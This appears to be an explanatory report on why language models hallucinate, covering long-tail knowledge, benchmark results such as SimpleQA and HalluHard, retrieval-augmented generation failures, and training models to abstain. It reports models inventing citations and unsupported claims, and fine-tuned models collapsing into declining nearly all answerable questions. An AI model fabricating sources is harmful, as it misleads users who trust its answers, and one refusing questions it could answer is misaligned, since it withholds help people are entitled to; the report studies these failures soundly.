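Returns from larger models diminish because most facts are rare. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a steep power law in web text, with a few facts appearing constantly and most appearing seldom. Suppose there are a billion facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose also that people ask about each fact as often as it appears. A model that retains the million most common facts holds a thousandth of the total but can answer about 68% of the questions. Retaining ten times as many raises this to 78%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 89%.

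In this example, each tenfold increase adds about 11 percentage points. So if the number of facts a model retains grows in proportion to its parameters, its accuracy grows with the logarithm of its size. Someone who asks only about obscure subjects will find the model much less accurate than these averages.

### Counting how often a fact appears

The main evidence for this account comes from two papers from 2022 on models that are now long out of date. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often facts appear in the training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, because when they checked one matching document by hand for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question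 and another 27% contained something relevant.

In one test, models whose training text was public answered trivia questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% correctly when ten documents in its training text were relevant to the question and more than 55% when ten thousand were. People who were given the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder.

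A retraining experiment gave stronger evidence that the documents caused the correct answers. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They then removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original collection. The two models did about equally badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

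Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used an easier-to-obtain measure of frequency, the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions made from facts in the public database Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of fact such as a person's occupation or a film's director. For nearly every kind, models answered more accurately about popular subjects. The correlation between popularity and accuracy was stronger in larger models, at about 0.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

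Larger models improved mostly on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, since a person's name often suggests a nationality.

Kandpal and colleagues call larger size highly beneficial for rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found no appreciable improvement, but their results differ less than their wording suggests. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its size, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the parameters by the same factor. By extending the line, they estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times its actual size, to match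 people who could read the relevant text. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy, so the estimate is very loose.

They also doubted that more text would help much, because five training collections assembled by different groups covered the same facts heavily and neglected the same others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### When larger models repeated more myths

When many people write the same falsehood, a model that predicts human text better should also be more likely to repeat it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

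The share of true answers fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20% for the largest. Lin and colleagues counted empty or irrelevant replies as true if they stated nothing false, and the small models gave many of these. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. Much of the decline therefore came from larger models giving false answers where smaller ones had said nothing useful. This does not explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse when choosing between supplied answers.

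The selection of questions could have exaggerated the result. Lin and colleagues discarded candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions biased against it. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. On those, the average truth score still fell, from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. The misconceptions were therefore a more likely cause of the decline than the form of the questions.

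Post-training reversed the trend. Lin and colleagues added results for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and for an early Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless. At the largest sizes, both families improved with size on the multiple-choice questions. The same Anthropic model without this extra training still got worse with size, so the reversal in that family can be attributed to post-training.

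TruthfulQA is now of little use for comparing leading models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the older tests on which modern models score too well to be told apart. Its questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so developers could have trained models on them. A high score is good evidence that a model avoids the myths in TruthfulQA, but weaker evidence that it avoids misconceptions that no test covers.

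### More correct answers, and a varying number of wrong ones

Accuracy on obscure facts has risen considerably since 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on SimpleQA, which OpenAI released that year. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues recorded 34% for GPT-4o, 40% for GPT-4.1 and 51% for GPT-5. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 55%. Kalai and colleagues recorded 71% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on the original questions. Average scores on the two versions are almost the same, so the comparison is reasonable.

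The choice of questions makes this progress look slightly larger than it is. When Haas and colleagues reduced the set, they favoured questions that GPT-4o and two other models of its time had answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while GPT-5's was 1.8 points higher.

Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen similarly. When the test launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67% on the original version. That model also has the highest accuracy on the revised version of October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues had published only a tenth of the original questions, so training on leaked answers is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

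These results are better than the BLOOM extrapolation would suggest, although the tests differ. The BLOOM line shows the effect of enlarging a model while keeping its training text the same. Developers have since changed the text and the training methods too, so accuracy could rise without anything like 10¹⁸ parameters.

The number of wrong answers depends on accuracy and on how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. If A is accuracy and H is the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

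W = (1 − A) × H

Fable 5.1 gave about half as many wrong answers in September 2026 as GPT-5 did at launch, almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5 failed to give the correct answer to 61% of questions, and in 81% of those cases (its hallucination rate) it gave a wrong answer. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 33% and 73%, or about 24 wrong answers. With GPT-5's hallucination rate, Fable 5.1 would have given about 27.

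Model size is a poor guide to hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with only 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size.

The same pattern appears within families of models on SimpleQA Verified. The table below uses the accuracy and attempt rates that Haas and colleagues report, and lists each family from smallest model to largest. The last column is the equivalent of H.

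| Percentage of questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as % of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 24 |
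| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 20 |

The larger models gave more correct answers in all three families. GPT-5 also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as GPT-5 mini, because it seldom declined to answer. In the Gemini family, wrong answers fell as correct ones increased, since even the smallest model attempted most questions. GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the same accuracy, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers, so the amount a model knows can't explain the difference.

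Models may even be more likely to guess about a subject when their training text contains a little about it. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that real items leave some traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a larger model could recognise more subjects without having enough information to answer questions about them.

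### Separating size from everything else

The models in the HalluHard test also hallucinate less as they get larger. These are the rates that Fan and colleagues report without web search:

| Hallucination rate on HalluHard, % | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
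| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |

The coding column counts responses rather than claims. Legal questions and coding account for about 84% of the improvement from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, and about three-quarters of the improvement from Haiku to Opus. On research and medical questions, more than four-fifths of Opus's claims still failed. These questions require details that may appear only in the full text of a paper or guideline, and so may be rare in training text.

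The average fell by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, about as much as it fell from nano to GPT-5. But the medical rate fell by 20 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, compared with only 2.5 from nano to GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so GPT-5.2 may be larger than GPT-5, but it may also have had newer training text or different post-training. Comparisons between a company's small and large models have the same uncertainty, because the company can train them differently.

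Testing only facts that a model has probably read removes part of this uncertainty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the from-memory test in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite uses only answers that Wikipedia supports. Wrong answers on this test are more likely to come from poor retention, which size should improve, than from facts missing from the training text. Differences in post-training can still affect the scores.

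The BLOOM and GPT-Neo comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of size, because each family's developers trained models of several sizes on the same text. Kandpal and colleagues found that, on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter model. But the GPT-Neo and GPT-3 models compared in PopQA differ in training text as well as size.

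The BLOOM experiments measured only correct answers, so they can't show whether size alone makes a model guess less. To test this for a current assistant, a developer would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same post-training, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

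## How much has giving models sources to read helped?

Even large models lack facts that appear rarely or never in their training text. Retrieval helps by fetching documents from a search engine or database and adding them to the prompt. If the prompt includes a table of fuel values, a model asked for the heating value of coal coke can copy 24.8 from the table instead of trying to recall it. Retrieval also lets a model answer questions about events after its training ended and gives readers a source to check.

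In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues connected a text generator to a searchable index of Wikipedia and gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A year later, Kurt Shuster and colleagues reported that retrieval reduced hallucination in chatbots. By 2023, companies selling legal research tools were promising much more. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) quote Casetext's claim about "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" legal citations.

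### Where errors can enter

A system with a search tool works through six steps, and each can introduce an error. Suppose a user asks how fast e-scooters may go in Springfield.

1. Deciding whether to search: the model answers from memory and gives a limit that the city has since changed.
2. Forming the query: the model searches for Springfield, Illinois, but the user lives in Springfield, Massachusetts.
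3. Ranking: the search engine puts a scooter company's old blog post above the city's current rules.
4. Reading: the rules allow 15 mph on roads and 8 mph on shared paths, and the model mixes them up.
5. Writing: the model adds that riders must wear helmets, which the rules don't mention.
6. Citing: the model links to the city's home page, which has nothing on scooters.

Mistakes in reading and writing are faithfulness errors. The bad link is a content error because the source exists but doesn't support the claim. It would be a reference error if the page didn't exist. A bad query or ranking can lead to an answer that matches its source but is still wrong for the user, such as the wrong speed limit. HalluHard's definition of hallucination excludes such cases.

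If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would go right only 74% of the time. Real systems can do better because they can search again after a poor result.

The program that Fan and colleagues wrote to judge HalluHard answers is a retrieval system. For each claim, a language model writes a query and a search engine returns five candidate sources. The program typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. The model then decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again, for up to five rounds. Finally, the program cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.

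To choose the blocks, the program uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. Systems of this kind usually compare the vector q for the query with the vector d for each block by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The formula measures how closely subjects match, so an old speed limit and the one that replaced it will get nearly equal scores. The system needs other information, such as the date on the page, to determine which one is in force.

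Ambiguous questions often lead to bad queries. Researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University built DiscoBench, a test of 211 multi-step tasks containing 463 ambiguous points, such as a description that fits two people. At each checkpoint, the model can search, ask the user, or answer. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, the best of eleven models completed 43.1% of the tasks when not warned about the ambiguity, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 39.8%. Searching repeatedly often worked less well than guessing. The researchers planted these ambiguities, so ordinary questions should go wrong less often. But a model that settles on the wrong person early can then report accurate facts about them instead of the person the user meant.

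Models also tend to search for information that matches the answers they would already give. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a study by the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. More than half of the search queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had found, and the share rose to between 70% and 80% as the search went on. When the results contained relevant evidence, the four models in this part of the study used it only 25% to 32% of the time.

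Even a good query may return poor results. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search gives conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On its hardest set, leading models that don't reason step by step, such as GPT-4.1, had close to zero accuracy. This is a worst case, because the set consists of questions that such models fail.

A model can also read too little of a good source. If it reads only the short extracts that search engines return, it may miss the table or footnote that settles a question, or be misled by an ambiguous extract. Fan and colleagues noticed both problems in an older fact-checking program that relied on extracts. It could reject a true claim because the extract omitted the supporting passage, or accept a false one because the extract was ambiguous.

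### The same questions with and without search

Short factual questions show how much search can help. GPT-4o scored below 50% on SimpleQA from memory, and Fan and colleagues cite 90% for a version of the model with search. Some of the gain could come from finding the test's answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examined three benchmarks, including SimpleQA, and found that search agents retrieved the answers to about 3% of the questions from Hugging Face, a site that hosts test datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. Copies elsewhere on the web may also have helped, but leaks on this scale are far too small to explain a gain of more than 40 points.

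HalluHard is a much harder test, and Fan and colleagues ran two models on it with and without search. The coding figures again count responses rather than claims.

| Hallucination rate on HalluHard, % | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | Relative change | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | −26% | 33.5 | 35.6 | +6% |
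| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | −65% | 75.3 | 52.6 | −30% |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | −66% | 74.0 | 48.8 | −34% |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | +13% | 32.2 | 15.8 | −51% |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | −50% | 53.8 | 38.2 | −29% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, and more than nine-tenths of that improvement came from research and medical questions, where larger models had helped least. Search can supply the full text of a paper or guideline, so it directly addresses errors in those areas that come from gaps in the model's knowledge.

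The results in the other two areas were mixed. In coding, search halved GPT-5.2's error rate, but Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. Most of that rise came from Elixir, a less common programming language, where its rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT-5.2's legal rate also rose, by 2.1 points. Neither rise is good evidence that search caused more errors. When Fan and colleagues varied the randomness setting of another model, GLM-4.7, its legal rate moved between 64.6% and 69.4% in no consistent direction, and its coding rate moved by almost three points.

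Strict marking may explain part of the small benefit in law. Models were told to cite legal authorities down to the page or paragraph. The judge rejects a citation if any detail is wrong, so a model that finds the right case but gives the wrong page still fails.

The paper reports results with search for only these two models, both from late 2025. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini because their judge could not open the links its search tool returned, and open-weight models because the companies' programming interfaces had no built-in search.

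### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues report that, on research questions, search reduced reference errors by a larger proportion than content errors. Opus's reference errors fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, a reduction of 82%, while its content errors fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, a reduction of 65%. The difference was larger for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its reference errors fell by 77%, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content errors fell by only 30%, from 73.8% to 51.6%.

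These two categories overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference errors from the total hallucination rate leaves the claims with a real source that fails to support them. If both sets of figures cover the same claims, every 100 claims divide as follows:

| Research questions, per 100 claims | No matching source | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
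|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |

Search halved the number of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them for Opus, but barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement therefore came from a drop in missing sources. Among GPT-5.2's claims with real sources, the share that the source didn't support fell from 66% without search to about 49% with it. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

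The errors that remain are also harder to catch. When the models answered without search, a reader who only checked that each source existed would have caught 46% of Opus's hallucinated claims and 37% of GPT-5.2's. When the models used search, the same reader would have caught 24% and 12%, and would have had to read the sources to find the rest.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining content errors. The first is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model could therefore find a paper, cite it correctly, and describe its contents without having read them. The second is the models' choice of sources. Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, which may explain much of the gap between the two. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from choosing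 sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might prefer GPT's sources.

These figures are somewhat inflated because the judge counts a real paper cited with the wrong year as a reference error, and a claim that the source only partly supports as a content error. Its decisions about content also differed from the human checkers' about 12% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may be the judge's mistakes. This makes Opus's 29.5% less certain, but the fall from 83.9% is far too large for the judge's mistakes to explain.

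### Legal research tools and news answers

Companies also build retrieval into products for particular professions. Magesh and Surani ran the first preregistered test of such tools in law, recording their plan before collecting results. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All did better than GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, but the results contradict the promise of hallucination-free citations.

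A tool that draws on a database of real cases is less likely to invent one. It can still misstate what a court decided, or retrieve a case that resembles the user's but comes from the wrong jurisdiction. These failures are closer to HalluHard's content errors than to its reference errors.

HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from this study, including bar exam problems and questions about changes in the law. On its legal questions, general-purpose models with search had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6%. These rates can't be compared with the earlier study's to judge progress since 2024, because HalluHard counts individual claims over three turns of conversation, while the earlier study counted answers. The legal companies have also had two years to change their products, so a new test is needed to show how well the current versions work.

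The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of news answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers about current affairs from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers, and that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

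The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing, so it is not a hallucination rate. An accurate answer can still credit the wrong broadcaster or give no source. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three would average about 35%. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate, but it includes outdated information, which can come from retrieving an old article and reporting it faithfully.

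An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found similar problems. EBU warns that its results from many broadcasters can't be compared directly with that study. The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds, though errors remained common. The October 2025 figures describe products that their makers update often, so they are a poor guide to what the same assistants do a year later. EBU (2025) said in its press release it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

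### Reading a document that someone else has chosen

A whole product's error rate doesn't show which step failed. Summarisation tests isolate reading and writing, because the tester supplies the document and the model doesn't have to search for it. Vectara designed its newer, harder set of documents to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. A good score on the old documents is therefore weak evidence of how faithfully a model will summarise a long technical report.

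Some additions to a summary are difficult to label. If an article says that a company has its head office in Paris and the summary calls the company French, the summary has gone beyond the article, but few readers would mind. People who check summaries by hand disagree about borderline cases, and a classifier with only two labels has to assign one of them to every such case. A rate of a few percent may therefore include additions that readers would welcome, but such additions are less likely to account for a much higher rate.

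The Grounding test in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite covers more kinds of request than summarisation. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* takes the suite's results as evidence that search tools help, but notes that Google built the benchmark and a Google model leads it. As precautions, Google keeps part of the test private so that developers can't train on it, uses outside data sources, and accepts models from other companies. Newsroom work also involves more time pressure and less complete material than these tests.

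The suite is less useful than HalluHard for measuring the effect of search. Its memory and search tests use different questions, so a higher score on the search test could mean that search helped or that the questions were easier. HalluHard gave the same model the same opening questions with and without search.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

Retrieval sometimes finds documents on the right subject that don't answer the question. The model should then search again or report that it couldn't find the answer, but the added text can make it less likely to do either.

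Suppose a user asks when a Mrs Ortiz joined the board of a company, and the system retrieves a page that gives 2014 as the year she joined the company. Without the page, a model that has never read about her may well say that it doesn't know. With the page, it has a matching name and a year to copy. Text in the prompt makes the same words more likely in the answer, which is also why retrieval works. Training examples may also teach the model that when a question comes with a document, the document contains the answer.

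Binary grading can add to the problem because a half-relevant document makes a guess slightly more likely to be right, which raises the guess's expected score.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) separates these failures from poor reading by labeling documents according to whether a reader could infer the answer from them. It separately grades the model's replies as correct, abstaining or hallucinated. A wrong answer from sufficient documents indicates that the model misread or ignored them. If the documents were insufficient, it should have searched again or abstained. A single hallucination rate would combine these two failures, although the first calls for better reading and the second for better search or more willingness to abstain.

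This check covers only what follows from the text. The scooter company's old blog post contains enough information to answer the Springfield question, but that answer is out of date.

The Harbin study tested an extreme case of insufficient documents by letting models search as usual but removing every document that supported the correct answer. All the models did worse than they had without a search tool. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% correct to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5% to 2.3%. The Decoder interprets this as search drawing models away from correct answers they already had.

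Unhelpful results clearly made these models answer far fewer questions correctly, but the figures don't show whether the models gave wrong answers or declined to answer instead. If a model remembered an answer but withheld it because a search didn't confirm it, its accuracy would fall without any new hallucination, whereas switching to a wrong answer from an irrelevant page would add one. Separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions would distinguish the two.

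A model also reads its own earlier replies. On HalluHard's legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own mistakes. When answering research questions without search, GPT-5.2 gave 166 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 34 of them later, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

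### Does a model with search still need to know things?

If a model can answer at least 90% of short factual questions with search, one could argue that how much it knows without search is unimportant, and that tests such as AA-Omniscience, which forbid tools, measure an ability users no longer need. This argument is strongest for a single, clearly worded question whose answer is on an easily found page.

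The usual reply is that a model can't look up every claim it makes. HalluHard gives some idea of how much work that would take. The ten answers that human checkers examined contained about 12 claims each. The judging program could use up to five rounds of search per claim, or about 60 for a single answer. The human checkers spent around ten hours on the ten answers because they had to understand the papers first.

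Cost is less of an obstacle than these numbers suggest. The judge's search calls for all ten answers cost about $0.11, although having a language model read the results cost more. A law firm could afford to have a program check every citation in a finished memo. The reply is stronger for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that writes software relies on many small beliefs about functions and file formats, most of which it never states as claims that anyone could check.

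A model's knowledge also affects how well it searches. BrowseComp consists of complex questions meant to require browsing several websites. When the Harbin researchers took away all tools, MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of the questions from memory, so a high score partly reflects what a model already knows. The researchers therefore wrote LiveBrowseComp, whose 335 questions each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the test was written. They avoided famous events so that models would be unlikely to know the answers already. The Decoder reports that search performance "falls apart" when models have to go beyond what they know.

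This is evidence that current search agents depend on memory, but it doesn't show that they always will. If a model uses less than a third of the relevant evidence it finds, a developer could improve it a great deal by training it to use more of that evidence, without adding any facts to its parameters.

Fan and colleagues expect more progress on detailed answers with citations, where models can use more computing time and read their sources more carefully. They think obscure facts will remain difficult because new ones keep appearing. For such facts, they recommend search and better estimates of uncertainty, since overconfidence can keep a model from searching when it needs to.

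## Can models be trained to say they do not know?

A model that lacks a fact and has no document containing it can still avoid a false statement by declining to answer. To decline the right questions, it needs an internal signal of how likely it is to be correct, and post-training has to make its answers depend on that signal. Experiments suggest that models have a rough signal of this kind. Developers can train models to act on it, but if the reward is slightly too strict, the model can end up declining every question.

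### Signs that models know what they know

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models can tell when their answers are right. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Larger models did better at this, and on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format their confidence closely matched their accuracy. They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before proposing any answer. The models could partly do this on new kinds of question, but their predictions were less well calibrated there.

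OpenAI found a similar match between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy after pretraining, and a worse one after post-training. A pretrained model can therefore estimate its own accuracy well, but training it to be an assistant can partly undo this.

Later researchers looked for the signal inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's small Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features, each active for a particular kind of input. Some features became active when the prompt named a film, song, city or athlete that the model knew facts about, and others became active for names it did not know. Artificially switching on the "unknown" features made the chat version decline to answer questions about names it knew, while switching on the "known" features made it invent details about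 names it did not know. The team had found these features in the pretrained model, so post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to declining.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for a familiar name suppress them. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model lacked information about what he had published.

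A model's familiarity with a name is thus an imperfect guide to whether it knows a particular fact about the thing named. This would explain why models in the experiment by Fan and colleagues declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about obscure real ones. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while one that knows some has to estimate whether it knows enough to answer.

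Asking a model the same question several times gives another signal of whether it knows the answer, and this one requires no access to the model's internals. When Kalai and colleagues asked a popular chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. They propose abstaining when two answers disagree, but this can't catch a learned falsehood that the model repeats every time.

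### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach abstention is to show the model examples of it. In R-Tuning, a method published in 2024, developers first ask the model a set of questions with known answers. If the model answers a question wrongly or inconsistently, they replace the known answer with "I don't know". They then fine-tune the model on the altered set.

The labels describe what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and they can go out of date as training changes that. A model can also generalize too broadly from the training and decline questions it could have answered. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using questions that people had typed into Google. On similar questions, its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, and its right answers fell from 38.7% to 24.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a set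 of multiple-choice science questions, the same model's right answers fell from 81.7% to 10.3%, and it declined 87.8% of the questions.

A test on an even smaller model also failed. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on questions about American rivers, replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate by their measure, and it declined 63.7% of the questions it should have declined. Its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6%.

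Several details make this result hard to interpret beyond the fact that the attempt failed:

- Another copy of the model, which they fine-tuned on the facts alone, also fell to 8.5%. The fine-tuning itself may therefore have done the damage, whatever it taught about abstaining.
- They tested the original model on 7,839 questions and the fine-tuned ones on about 17,725.
- They call 56.7% barely better than chance, but they count an abstention as appropriate when their database does not support an answer. Random abstention would therefore score whatever share of the questions had no supported answer, which need not be half.
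- Each result comes from a single run, and the two researchers were promoting a rival method.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's own method uses a separate program to check each claim against the database and block any claim without support. They report that it gave no false answers to questions the database could not support. The method doesn't depend on the model's self-knowledge, but it covers only facts in the database, and they assumed in their test that the program extracted every claim correctly.

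### Setting a price on wrong answers

Reinforcement learning offers more control, because developers can choose how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a chance c of being right will on average score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

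by answering. The denominator is positive, so answering beats abstaining only when c is greater than t.

With a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points and should abstain. The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.

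Binary grading is the special case with no penalty for wrong answers and a threshold of zero. The AA-Omniscience net score has a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that the same model could guess freely when someone wants ideas and hold back when someone is checking a dose.

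The calculation determines when a model should answer, provided the model already has an accurate value for c. An overconfident model will answer too often under any of these penalties. Training is also difficult because reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the model produces during training.

### How training can collapse into constant abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned r. If c is the probability of being right, answering earns 2c − 1 points on average, so it scores better than abstaining when c exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams with four options and an added "I don't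 know".

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite right, % | Granite wrong, % | Granite declined, % | Qwen right, % | Qwen wrong, % | Qwen declined, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

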